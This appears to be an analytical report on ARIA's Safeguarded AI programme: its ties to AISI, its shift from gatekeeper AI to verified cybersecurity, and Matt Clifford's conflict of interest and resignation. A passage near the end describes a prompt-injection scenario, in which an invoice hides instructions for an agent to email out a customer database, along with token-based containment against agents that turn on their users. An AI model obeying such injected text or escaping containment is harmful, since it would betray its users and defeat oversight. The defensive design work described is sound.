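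AISI described two other projects at length. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists at Stanford are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable. AISI did not mention Safeguarded AI's tools in either description. Probably none of the 60 projects planned to rely on them, because the tools were far from ready. In June 2025 ARIA expected its theorists to finish specifying the toolkit's language in September 2026 and its engineers to finish the software a year later. A grant-holder could still have borrowed some of the mathematics.

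### What ARIA's plans say about AISI

ARIA wrote most openly about AISI in its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, when it was looking for people to found the machine learning organisation. It called its work "deeply complementary" to AISI's. AISI did technical work that directly informed policy, while ARIA funded basic research that might open up new options in three to ten years. ARIA also planned to help AISI analyse what a safety case for a guaranteed-safe system would look like.

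This division of labour was sensible, and the work on safety cases would have been a good example of coordination. AISI needed to know what evidence a developer could one day offer, and ARIA was paying people to produce that evidence. The two bodies do not seem to have published a joint analysis, though ARIA may have commented on drafts.

ARIA raised the subject again in its June 2025 call for the £18 million award, which required applicants to explain how they would work with AISI, similar institutes abroad and leading AI companies. The winner would have done much of its research in secret, to stop dangerous AI capabilities from leaking, so it would have needed formal arrangements to share findings with AISI.

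By May 2026 the references to AISI had disappeared, and ARIA did not name it in the new thesis or in the call for cybersecurity projects that followed. In the call, ARIA took its definition of critical infrastructure from another British security body and its main examples of AI-driven hacking from Anthropic. AISI's pages about the Alignment Project list ARIA as a partner but do not mention Safeguarded AI.

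ARIA had no duty to list its government contacts in the thesis, a funding document written for applicants, but it is odd that it didn't mention the Alignment Project. In the thesis, ARIA treats it as an open question whether alignment methods will keep working as AI improves, and whether the best models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". ARIA promised to monitor this because its plan depends on AI agents that are reliable enough to do useful work. The Alignment Project was paying 60 teams to study closely related questions, with ARIA's support.

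### How ARIA dropped the machine learning organisation

ARIA had set aside £1 million to help teams write proposals for the machine learning organisation. To win the £18 million, an applicant also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. The deadline was 1 October 2025, and ARIA planned to tell applicants the result in November.

David Dalrymple, who was still programme director, explained what happened in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). As the deadline approached, he told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that they would probably reject every applicant. The technology officer asked whether they could stop. Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, but quickly agreed. They called Ilan Gur, the chief executive, who approved it.

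Dalrymple mentions neither Clifford nor Bengio in this account, although Bengio was meant to support the new organisation. The interview is short and promotional, so he could have left out a conversation with either of them. But he went through the decision step by step and credited the colleagues who had pushed him, which makes it less likely that an outside adviser was decisive.

Dalrymple's reason was that every leading AI model over the previous year had been more capable than he had predicted. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities the programme needed, whether or not ARIA paid for them. A specialised team might have spent two years and £18 million building something that an ordinary commercial model could do by the end of that time.

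This is a good argument about technical skills, but ARIA had also wanted the organisation, as a well-governed non-profit, to offer a different way to develop powerful AI. Faster progress at commercial companies would not provide that alternative. The programme's second reason for changing course better explains why ARIA gave up on it.

### Why international agreement mattered to the plan

In the 2026 thesis, Ammann wrote that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The original aim had been to persuade people that powerful AI should be used only through gatekeepers, by showing that they worked in fields such as energy.

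Gatekeepers offer much less protection if they are optional. Suppose one company releases its strongest model only behind gatekeepers, while its rivals sell direct access. Customers who find the checks slow or expensive can go to a rival, and so can anyone planning an attack. The careful company loses business, and the world is not much safer. If governments required gatekeepers everywhere, no company would lose business to rivals by using them.

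ARIA could pay for a demonstration but had no power to bring about such an agreement. The summits were one place where governments and AI companies might have reached it, and the international report could have given them a shared scientific case. The overlapping posts had the most potential here, because Bengio advised the programme and chaired the report, and Clifford had negotiated with governments and companies at Bletchley while chairing the agency that paid for Safeguarded AI.

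The summits and the report had not supplied what the plan needed. Summit declarations were not binding, and in January 2025 the International AI Safety Report told policymakers that provable safety was still theoretical. The programme's application teams were also not due to deliver working products or pilots until the end of 2027, so governments would have had little to agree on before then. Meanwhile, AI was advancing faster than ARIA had planned for.

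ARIA gave a related explanation when it dropped the next stage of its work in energy, supply chains and clinical trials. It had assumed that AI models with dangerous uses might not become openly available, but now considered this false. The assumption mattered because a gatekeeper can't restrain someone who has direct access to the model behind it.

ARIA has not said which events made it more pessimistic about international agreement. Bengio and Clifford both knew a lot about how governments were thinking, and either could have warned the programme team privately. The timing is weak evidence that the pessimism came from Ammann. In November 2025 Dalrymple attributed the cancellation entirely to AI progress, and the point about international agreement appears in the thesis Ammann published after taking over.

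The new aim was "societal resilience", which here means making the systems people depend on harder to attack. The programme no longer needs governments to agree, because a water company, for example, can install a more secure firewall without waiting for a treaty. It therefore has less need of a well-connected chair or adviser to persuade governments.

| | Original plan | Plan from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
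| Machine learning | An £18 million grant to one non-profit | Cancelled, with the £18 million moved to tools |
| Tools | Mainly for checking AI that controls physical systems such as power grids | For a wider range of systems, including software and computer hardware |
| Applications | Fields such as energy, supply chains and clinical trials | Cybersecurity first, with other fields possible later |
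| Openness | Much of the machine learning research kept secret | Tools free for others to use and build on by default |
| How the work would reduce AI risk | International agreement to use gatekeepers | Software and infrastructure that are harder to attack |

ARIA allowed the existing application teams to finish. There were nine, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, which worked on medicine supply chains, had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the chains. ARIA said it might extend funding for a few exceptional teams, but it cancelled the larger round of grants the teams had hoped to compete for.

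### Where ARIA got its evidence of AI progress

Dalrymple based his judgement partly on data from METR, an American non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would take to do them. ARIA illustrated his interview with a METR graph. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann also linked to METR, and to an index of AI capabilities from the research institute Epoch AI. She cited an Epoch test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists without help. Epoch estimated that human engineers would have needed two to 17 weeks.

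The METR page linked in the thesis dates from January 2026, two months after ARIA announced the cancellation, so it came too late to influence that first decision. It supports what Dalrymple had already concluded from earlier METR results and his own experience of new models.

AISI could have provided similar evidence, perhaps sooner. It has early access to leading models and publishes its own report on trends in frontier AI, which the thesis does not cite. If ARIA had relied on AISI's unpublished results, it might have been unable to say so, and would then have cited public figures that showed the same thing. But the public figures on METR's website were enough to support Dalrymple's conclusion and justify the decision, so there is no need to assume that AISI helped.

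### The new chief executive and programme director

Kathleen Fisher became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. Lewin (2025) reported in *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA* that she had spent three years running a DARPA office with more than 50 programmes, and was leading a cybersecurity initiative at RAND, an American research organisation, when ARIA chose her. Earlier in her career she had managed HACMS, a DARPA programme that used mathematical proof to secure the software in military vehicles. Expert hackers tried to break into a helicopter protected this way and failed.

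Fisher's background fits the new Safeguarded AI well, but she can't have been responsible for the first part of the change. Gur approved the cancellation of the machine learning grant, and Dalrymple was already proposing a mathematically verified firewall in a November 2025 interview, when Fisher had been named but had not started. He cited HACMS as proof that the approach worked and pointed out that Fisher, who had led it, was about to run ARIA. The wider move into cybersecurity came in 2026. Fisher may have encouraged it, or the programme team may have expected her to like it.

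Fisher's appointment as chief executive was Clifford's clearest use of his formal power during this period, since the law lets ARIA's chair appoint every chief executive after the first. The appointment may have affected Safeguarded AI more than any comments he could have made about the programme at board meetings. In his public statement, he praised her leadership in government research and her record of turning research into breakthroughs that changed industries. The statement didn't mention AI safety or AISI, and Fisher would have been a strong candidate to run any agency modelled on DARPA.

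Dalrymple handed the programme to Ammann that spring. ARIA presented the change as routine, because it wants programmes to outlast the people who designed them. Ammann had taken part in the decision to cancel the grant and had spoken for ARIA at the launch of AISI's fund. Her documented, if slight, connection to AISI's work ought to have made cooperation easier. Neither of her first major documents as director, the thesis and the cybersecurity call, mentions AISI.

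### The cybersecurity projects

The call opened in May 2026 with £20 million. Ammann argued for it in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter to a British technology society published in SoTA Letters. AI can now find security flaws that experts have missed for decades, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful checking. Attackers and defenders can both use this ability, but defenders also have to repair the flaw and install the repair on old systems that can't easily be switched off. Each repair fixes only one flaw, so Ammann would prefer software with a proof that whole classes of flaw are absent.

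Such proofs have taken too much work for most uses. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small but vital piece of operating system software, took about 27 person-years. AI may now be able to do much of that work. In a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 programming tasks, ordinary AI models produced verified code for 82% of tasks in the easiest of three proof languages and 27% in the hardest.

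A proof covers only what the people writing it thought to specify, and ARIA designed the programme around that weakness. Teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent group of hackers attacks it for a week, and the team spends the last week studying the results and choosing its next target. If the hackers succeed, the cause may well be a mistaken assumption rather than an error in the proof.

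By November 2026 ARIA was funding eight projects worth £22 million in total. One is meant to protect code on millions of Android devices. Another concerns ways to contain AI agents, AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks.

ARIA's call included a possible design for containing agents, though the funded project may use a different one. In this design, an agent receives a separate digital token for each file, tool or website it is allowed to use. It cannot forge a token, and if it creates another agent, it can pass on only permissions it already has. The proof would show that no agent can act without the right token.

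For example, an agent might read a company's invoices and draft payments. A criminal could send it an invoice with hidden instructions to email out the customer database. Even if the agent is completely fooled, the attempt fails because it has no token for the database or for email. It could still draft a payment to the criminal, because it has a token to draft payments. ARIA was clear about this limit, explaining that the design assumes an agent may turn against its user and restricts the damage it can do.

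The token system is more modest than the original gatekeeper because it doesn't need a model of the outside world. That makes it much easier to verify, and it could be useful within the programme's remaining year. But people still have to decide which permissions are safe to give.

Containing agents is also the part of ARIA's new work closest to AISI's concern with keeping advanced AI under human control. AISI could suggest ways an agent might try to escape, or test the finished system with a model that is good at hacking. ARIA has not announced any such role for AISI. In its call, ARIA asked for an outside contractor to carry out the attacks and offered the teams advice from its contacts in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, but did not say whether AISI was one of them.

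## 2025 to 2026: conflicts of interest and the resignation of ARIA's chair

In early 2025, Matt Clifford held three public posts connected with AI and owned stakes in dozens of companies. The government put detailed limits on his investments but largely left him to judge whether his public posts conflicted with each other. In September 2026 he took a job at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, and planned to stay on as ARIA's chair. Four days after the job became public, he decided to resign from ARIA.

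### Clifford's posts and investments

From 22 July to 3 September 2024, Clifford led the review behind the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which resulted in the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. In January 2025 he became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser while still chairing ARIA and sitting on AISI's advisory board.

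The UK government's register from February 2025 shows that he had many private interests alongside these posts. He was chief executive of Entrepreneur First and helped to direct or advise several other businesses. He had direct stakes in 39 businesses and money in six private funds. Some of the 39 worked on AI, including Helsing, which makes AI for the armed forces, and the San Francisco Compute Company, which sells computing power. A member of his family was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit, and had recently finished a secondment to DSIT. His direct investments did not include Anthropic, but the register did not list what the funds owned.

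DSIT attached fifteen conditions to Clifford's post as adviser, most of them about money. While he was adviser, he could not make new investments in any company that mainly worked on AI applications, model training, AI safety tools, digital skills or computing infrastructure. He needed the permanent secretary's written agreement to change the size of a holding in such a company. He also had to stay out of every public sector procurement decision.

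The strictest condition required Clifford to sell his shares in Faculty, a British AI company, as soon as he reasonably could and for no more than they were worth when he signed the agreement. The price limit prevented him from profiting if his advice to the government raised the company's value. He had sold the whole stake by February 2025.

For ten weeks after he stopped being adviser, Clifford still had to keep out of investment decisions at Entrepreneur First, unless the permanent secretary released him early. He left at the end of July 2025, so this restriction ended in early October. None of the published conditions stopped him from later working for an AI company, and he joined Anthropic more than a year after leaving.

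### Why the public posts got lighter treatment

DSIT dealt with Clifford's posts at AISI and ARIA in a single sentence. The department said it did "not anticipate" that either would conflict with his work as adviser, and asked him to tell the permanent secretary if he thought a conflict might arise. It misnamed ARIA as the "Advanced Inventions and Research Agency", which suggests that the sentence was written quickly.

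The difference follows from the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies, which requires board members to declare private interests, financial or not, that could conflict with their public duties or appear to. A seat at another public body is not a private interest in this sense. Clifford would not have gained financially from a larger AISI budget, and the government could reasonably expect two of its own bodies to have broadly the same aims.

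But public bodies can have competing interests, especially when they draw on the same budget. Suppose DSIT had £10 million left for AI safety research and asked Clifford, as the Prime Minister's adviser, whether it should go to ARIA, which he chaired, or AISI, which he also advised. He had nothing to gain financially, but he might have favoured the body whose success would reflect better on him, or the one whose plans he knew best. The limits on his investments would not have prevented this.

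Under another condition, Clifford was not to take part in a matter if a non-financial interest "might suggest a danger of bias". That could have covered such a case, but only if he noticed the problem himself or an official raised it. For his investments, by contrast, DSIT had decided in advance what he could not do.

Equally strict rules for the public posts would have required Clifford to recuse himself constantly, which would have kept him from helping ARIA and AISI work together. DSIT could have avoided most of this problem by listing the few decisions that called for recusal, such as how to divide money between the two bodies. There is no public example of Clifford using one of his public posts to favour another, so the light treatment of these posts may have done no harm.

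Clifford's private investments could also have conflicted with his public post if ARIA had considered a grant to a company he part-owned. The ban on procurement decisions might not have applied, because a research grant is not usually a purchase. ARIA would have had to rely on its own conflict policy.

### The abolition of DSIT

In early 2025 a single department, DSIT, could see all three of Clifford's public posts, because it had appointed him as adviser, housed AISI and sponsored ARIA. In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments.

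AISI moved to the Cabinet Office along with responsibility for AI strategy, according to *Machinery of Government changes*. Science and innovation went to the Department for Business and Trade, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) and took over sponsorship of ARIA. The government argued that technology and innovation underpinned every industry and public service, and so belonged in the departments where they could have the most direct effect.

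Dunlop called the change a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government, a think tank. She conceded that most of DSIT's work was returning to where it had been before 2023. But DSIT had been able to consider AI together with other technologies, and she expected coordination to be much harder with the work spread over three departments. Clifford also called the decision "a big mistake" and said it would waste valuable time, according to the business magazine Raconteur.

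The two bodies kept some official link. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, works for both the Cabinet Office and BIST, but a different BIST minister, Chris McDonald, deals with ARIA. In September, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, sent Narayan one letter asking about both AI safety and ARIA. McDonald answered the ARIA questions and told her that Narayan would reply separately about AI safety.

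Now that ARIA and AISI no longer share a department, someone who sits on both boards could be more useful than before, because they would still know whom to contact. In September 2025 Clifford said in evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that, to reach teams outside DSIT, "we tend to use DSIT as our channel" (*Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025). AISI was then inside DSIT, so a programme director who wanted its help could go through officials who already worked with both bodies. Those officials may now be in different buildings or different jobs. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned after the announcement that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

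The opposing argument is that an adviser's contacts are not enough. Under DSIT, a shared adviser could suggest a joint project and one Secretary of State could support it. After July 2026, the same project might need support from both BIST, whose main concern is industrial growth, and the Cabinet Office, which was trying to spread AI across the civil service. An adviser without a budget can't do much if the two departments disagree about who should pay.

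The abolition probably made personal links more useful for passing on advice but less useful for arranging joint funding. It also made conflicts of interest harder to oversee, because BIST could examine a person's role at ARIA and the Cabinet Office could examine the same person's role at AISI without either department considering the two together.

### The appointment at Anthropic

Clifford's case was one of the first that BIST had to handle. On 31 July 2026, nine days after the government published its plan to create the department, officials learned that he intended to join Anthropic. The dates come from a letter that the minister, Chris McDonald (2026), sent to Onwurah on 18 September.

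Officials assessed whether Clifford could take the job and still chair ARIA. They had to consider perceived conflicts as well as actual ones. In August they agreed safeguards with the interim permanent secretary. Clifford would withdraw from decisions that people could see as benefiting Anthropic, and neither he nor ARIA would let the company take advantage of information he had obtained as chair.

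His second term at ARIA seems to have begun while this was going on. He later wrote that he had completed his first full term in August 2026. ARIA's accounts had already given 2030 as the end of his time as chair, so ministers had presumably reappointed him before they heard about Anthropic. The end of his first term would have been a natural time to leave, but BIST chose to manage the conflict.

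Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public on 2 September. He was to be managing director of international affairs, in charge of the company's relations with governments outside North America, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. The job was full-time and included relations with the British government, which had appointed him to ARIA.

Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September. In her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the Anthropic job a "global lobbying role" and said Clifford's plan to remain at ARIA was a "clear conflict of interest" because ARIA invests public money in advanced research, much of which concerns AI or depends on it. She asked how the government had assessed the conflict and how it would protect ARIA's independence and its commercially valuable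 information. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, and he announced it the next day. In his resignation letter he wrote that he did not want his new job to "distract from the vital work that ARIA does". The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford presented the decision as his own. Both accounts could be true, since MPs could make it hard for him to stay even though they could not dismiss him.

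### The rules for his last two months

Clifford did not leave at once, because Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, had asked him to stay until 6 November. McDonald listed the rules that would apply in the meantime:

- Clifford had to withdraw from discussions and decisions, including those on funding, that could affect the AI sector in a way that gave Anthropic a disproportionate benefit.
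- He could not use information from ARIA to help Anthropic, and he had to keep sensitive government information confidential. ARIA also had to take care over how it shared sensitive information about Anthropic or the AI sector.
- ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic while he was interim chair, and he had to stay out of all papers, discussions and decisions about possible ones.
- He could not use his position to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile, or appear to do so. The company was not to have better access or influence than other organisations.
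- He had to consider whether Anthropic's public positions might conflict with his duties at ARIA, and raise any concern as early as possible.

ARIA had to report to BIST every two weeks on how it was using the rules, and ARIA's chief executive had to brief the whole board. Seven weeks remained when McDonald wrote, so ARIA would have sent three or four reports. McDonald did not promise to publish them, but a member of the public could ask BIST for copies under the Freedom of Information Act.

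The ban on partnerships was the clearest rule because it required no judgement. It also caused little disruption, since ARIA could easily wait two months to sign an agreement. The same ban over a four-year term might have stopped ARIA from working with one of the most important companies in the field. This may be why McDonald, in describing the August safeguards, mentioned recusal and confidentiality but no such ban.

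The rule on recusal was harder to apply, because someone had to decide what counted as a disproportionate benefit. If ARIA's board discussed a programme whose researchers would use any commercial AI model they liked, Clifford could probably take part, because Anthropic's rivals would benefit too. If the board discussed cancelling work on a free model that competed with Claude, he would clearly have to leave the discussion. Many decisions would fall between these two cases.

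### Whether recusal could have worked

Nobody alleged that Clifford had done anything improper, and The Next Web reported that there was no evidence he had. An ARIA spokesperson defended the original arrangement, telling Sifted, a news site that covers start-ups, that BIST had formally reviewed it and agreed robust safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the new role would not conflict with Clifford's work at ARIA (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*).

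ARIA already had a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI companies, so its chair was going to work for one of its suppliers. Anthropic told Sifted that Clifford had taken no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and could not see them. ARIA's executives had handled the discussions behind an "ethical wall", a set of barriers that keeps information from a person with a conflict of interest, and had used outside lawyers.

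That is a good answer to the worry about the licence. Executives normally handle software contracts, and a board can discuss one without its chair. ARIA's process for awarding research grants also supports the defence. Ilan Gur, ARIA's chief executive until early 2026, told MPs in September 2025 that independent experts had reviewed the proposals for a programme on cooling the climate and made recommendations to him, and that he had approved the grants. If ARIA's other programmes worked similarly, Clifford had little direct influence over who received money.

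Onwurah's objection was broader. Because so much of ARIA's work involved AI, a chair with a stake in one AI company might have to recuse himself very often, or might take part in decisions he should have stayed out of. As an example of how common AI had become at ARIA, Gur told the committee that one programme director had prepared for a workshop with scientists by first holding one with 20 or 30 AI agents, which stood in for experts in different fields. Gur also hoped ARIA would become a leader in using AI to direct research. One of ARIA's newer research areas concerned ways for people's AI agents to trust each other, which matters commercially to any company that sells agents.

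Clifford also told the same hearing that ARIA would soon have to manage its portfolio more actively, moving public money towards whatever was working. The board would then compare programmes that used AI heavily with programmes that did not, and a chair who had withdrawn from every decision about AI could not help much with that.

Recusal was least suited to Clifford's dealings with ministers. ARIA's chair is the normal channel between its board and the Secretary of State, while Clifford's job at Anthropic was to deal with governments. He could have left every ARIA discussion about Anthropic and still met the same ministers on behalf of both organisations. A minister who wanted his advice about research funding might have been more willing to listen to him about AI regulation, even if neither intended it. BIST could reduce this risk by telling him not to mix the two roles, as the transition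 rules did, but it could not check every conversation. The conflict could probably be managed for two months, but it was too serious to manage for a whole term.

Some critics were more worried about people moving from government to AI companies in general. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it later argues for caution. Rishi Sunak, who had made Clifford his representative to the Bletchley summit, has also taken a role at Anthropic. Clifford's resignation from ARIA did not address this criticism, because he kept his knowledge of AI policy. A longer waiting period would have made that knowledge less current, but might also have discouraged people in industry from advising the government.

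Jones reported that Onwurah welcomed the resignation but warned that "important questions remain". She wanted to see the assessments of the conflict. McDonald briefly described the August assessment in his reply but did not include it, so outsiders still cannot tell how seriously officials took the risk or whether they considered asking Clifford to choose between the jobs. McDonald also did not say what kind of conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve. He expressed confidence in the rules for the transition, but he had asked officials to look at how to strengthen BIST's management of conflicts, which suggests he saw room for improvement.

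### ARIA's next chair and the seat at AISI

It is unclear who has chaired ARIA since 6 November. Neither ARIA nor BIST appears to have announced a successor to Clifford, though another non-executive director may have been running board meetings. For a time after Clifford joined Anthropic, ARIA's team page gave his new job title but still quoted him as chair.

Two months was a short time to find a new chair. ARIA opened applications for a new chief executive in July 2025, received 330, and expected to appoint someone only towards the end of the year. Ministers choose the chair, and after September they had reason to check candidates' links with AI companies carefully. Those checks could slow the search and rule out some of the people who know most about AI.

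No official record gives an end date for Clifford's seat on AISI's advisory board. Neither Onwurah's letter nor McDonald's reply mentions the seat, although it could have created a more serious conflict of interest than the one at ARIA. AISI tests the most advanced AI models, including some made by Anthropic. An Anthropic executive on the advisory board might have learned how AISI planned to test the company's next model, or what it had found when testing a competitor's.

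The silence most likely means he had already left. Onwurah had good reason to mention the seat if she thought he still held it, but in her letter she described him only as ARIA's chair and a former adviser to the Prime Minister. ARIA's updated biography of him mentioned the Bletchley summit but not AISI. Jade Leung's appointment as vice-chair that September also suggests he had left, though he could have stayed on as an ordinary board member.

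McDonald may also have left the seat out because it was not his responsibility. AISI belonged to the Cabinet Office by then, and he was writing for BIST. A freedom-of-information request to the Cabinet Office could show when Clifford left the board and whether its officials had reviewed his move to Anthropic.
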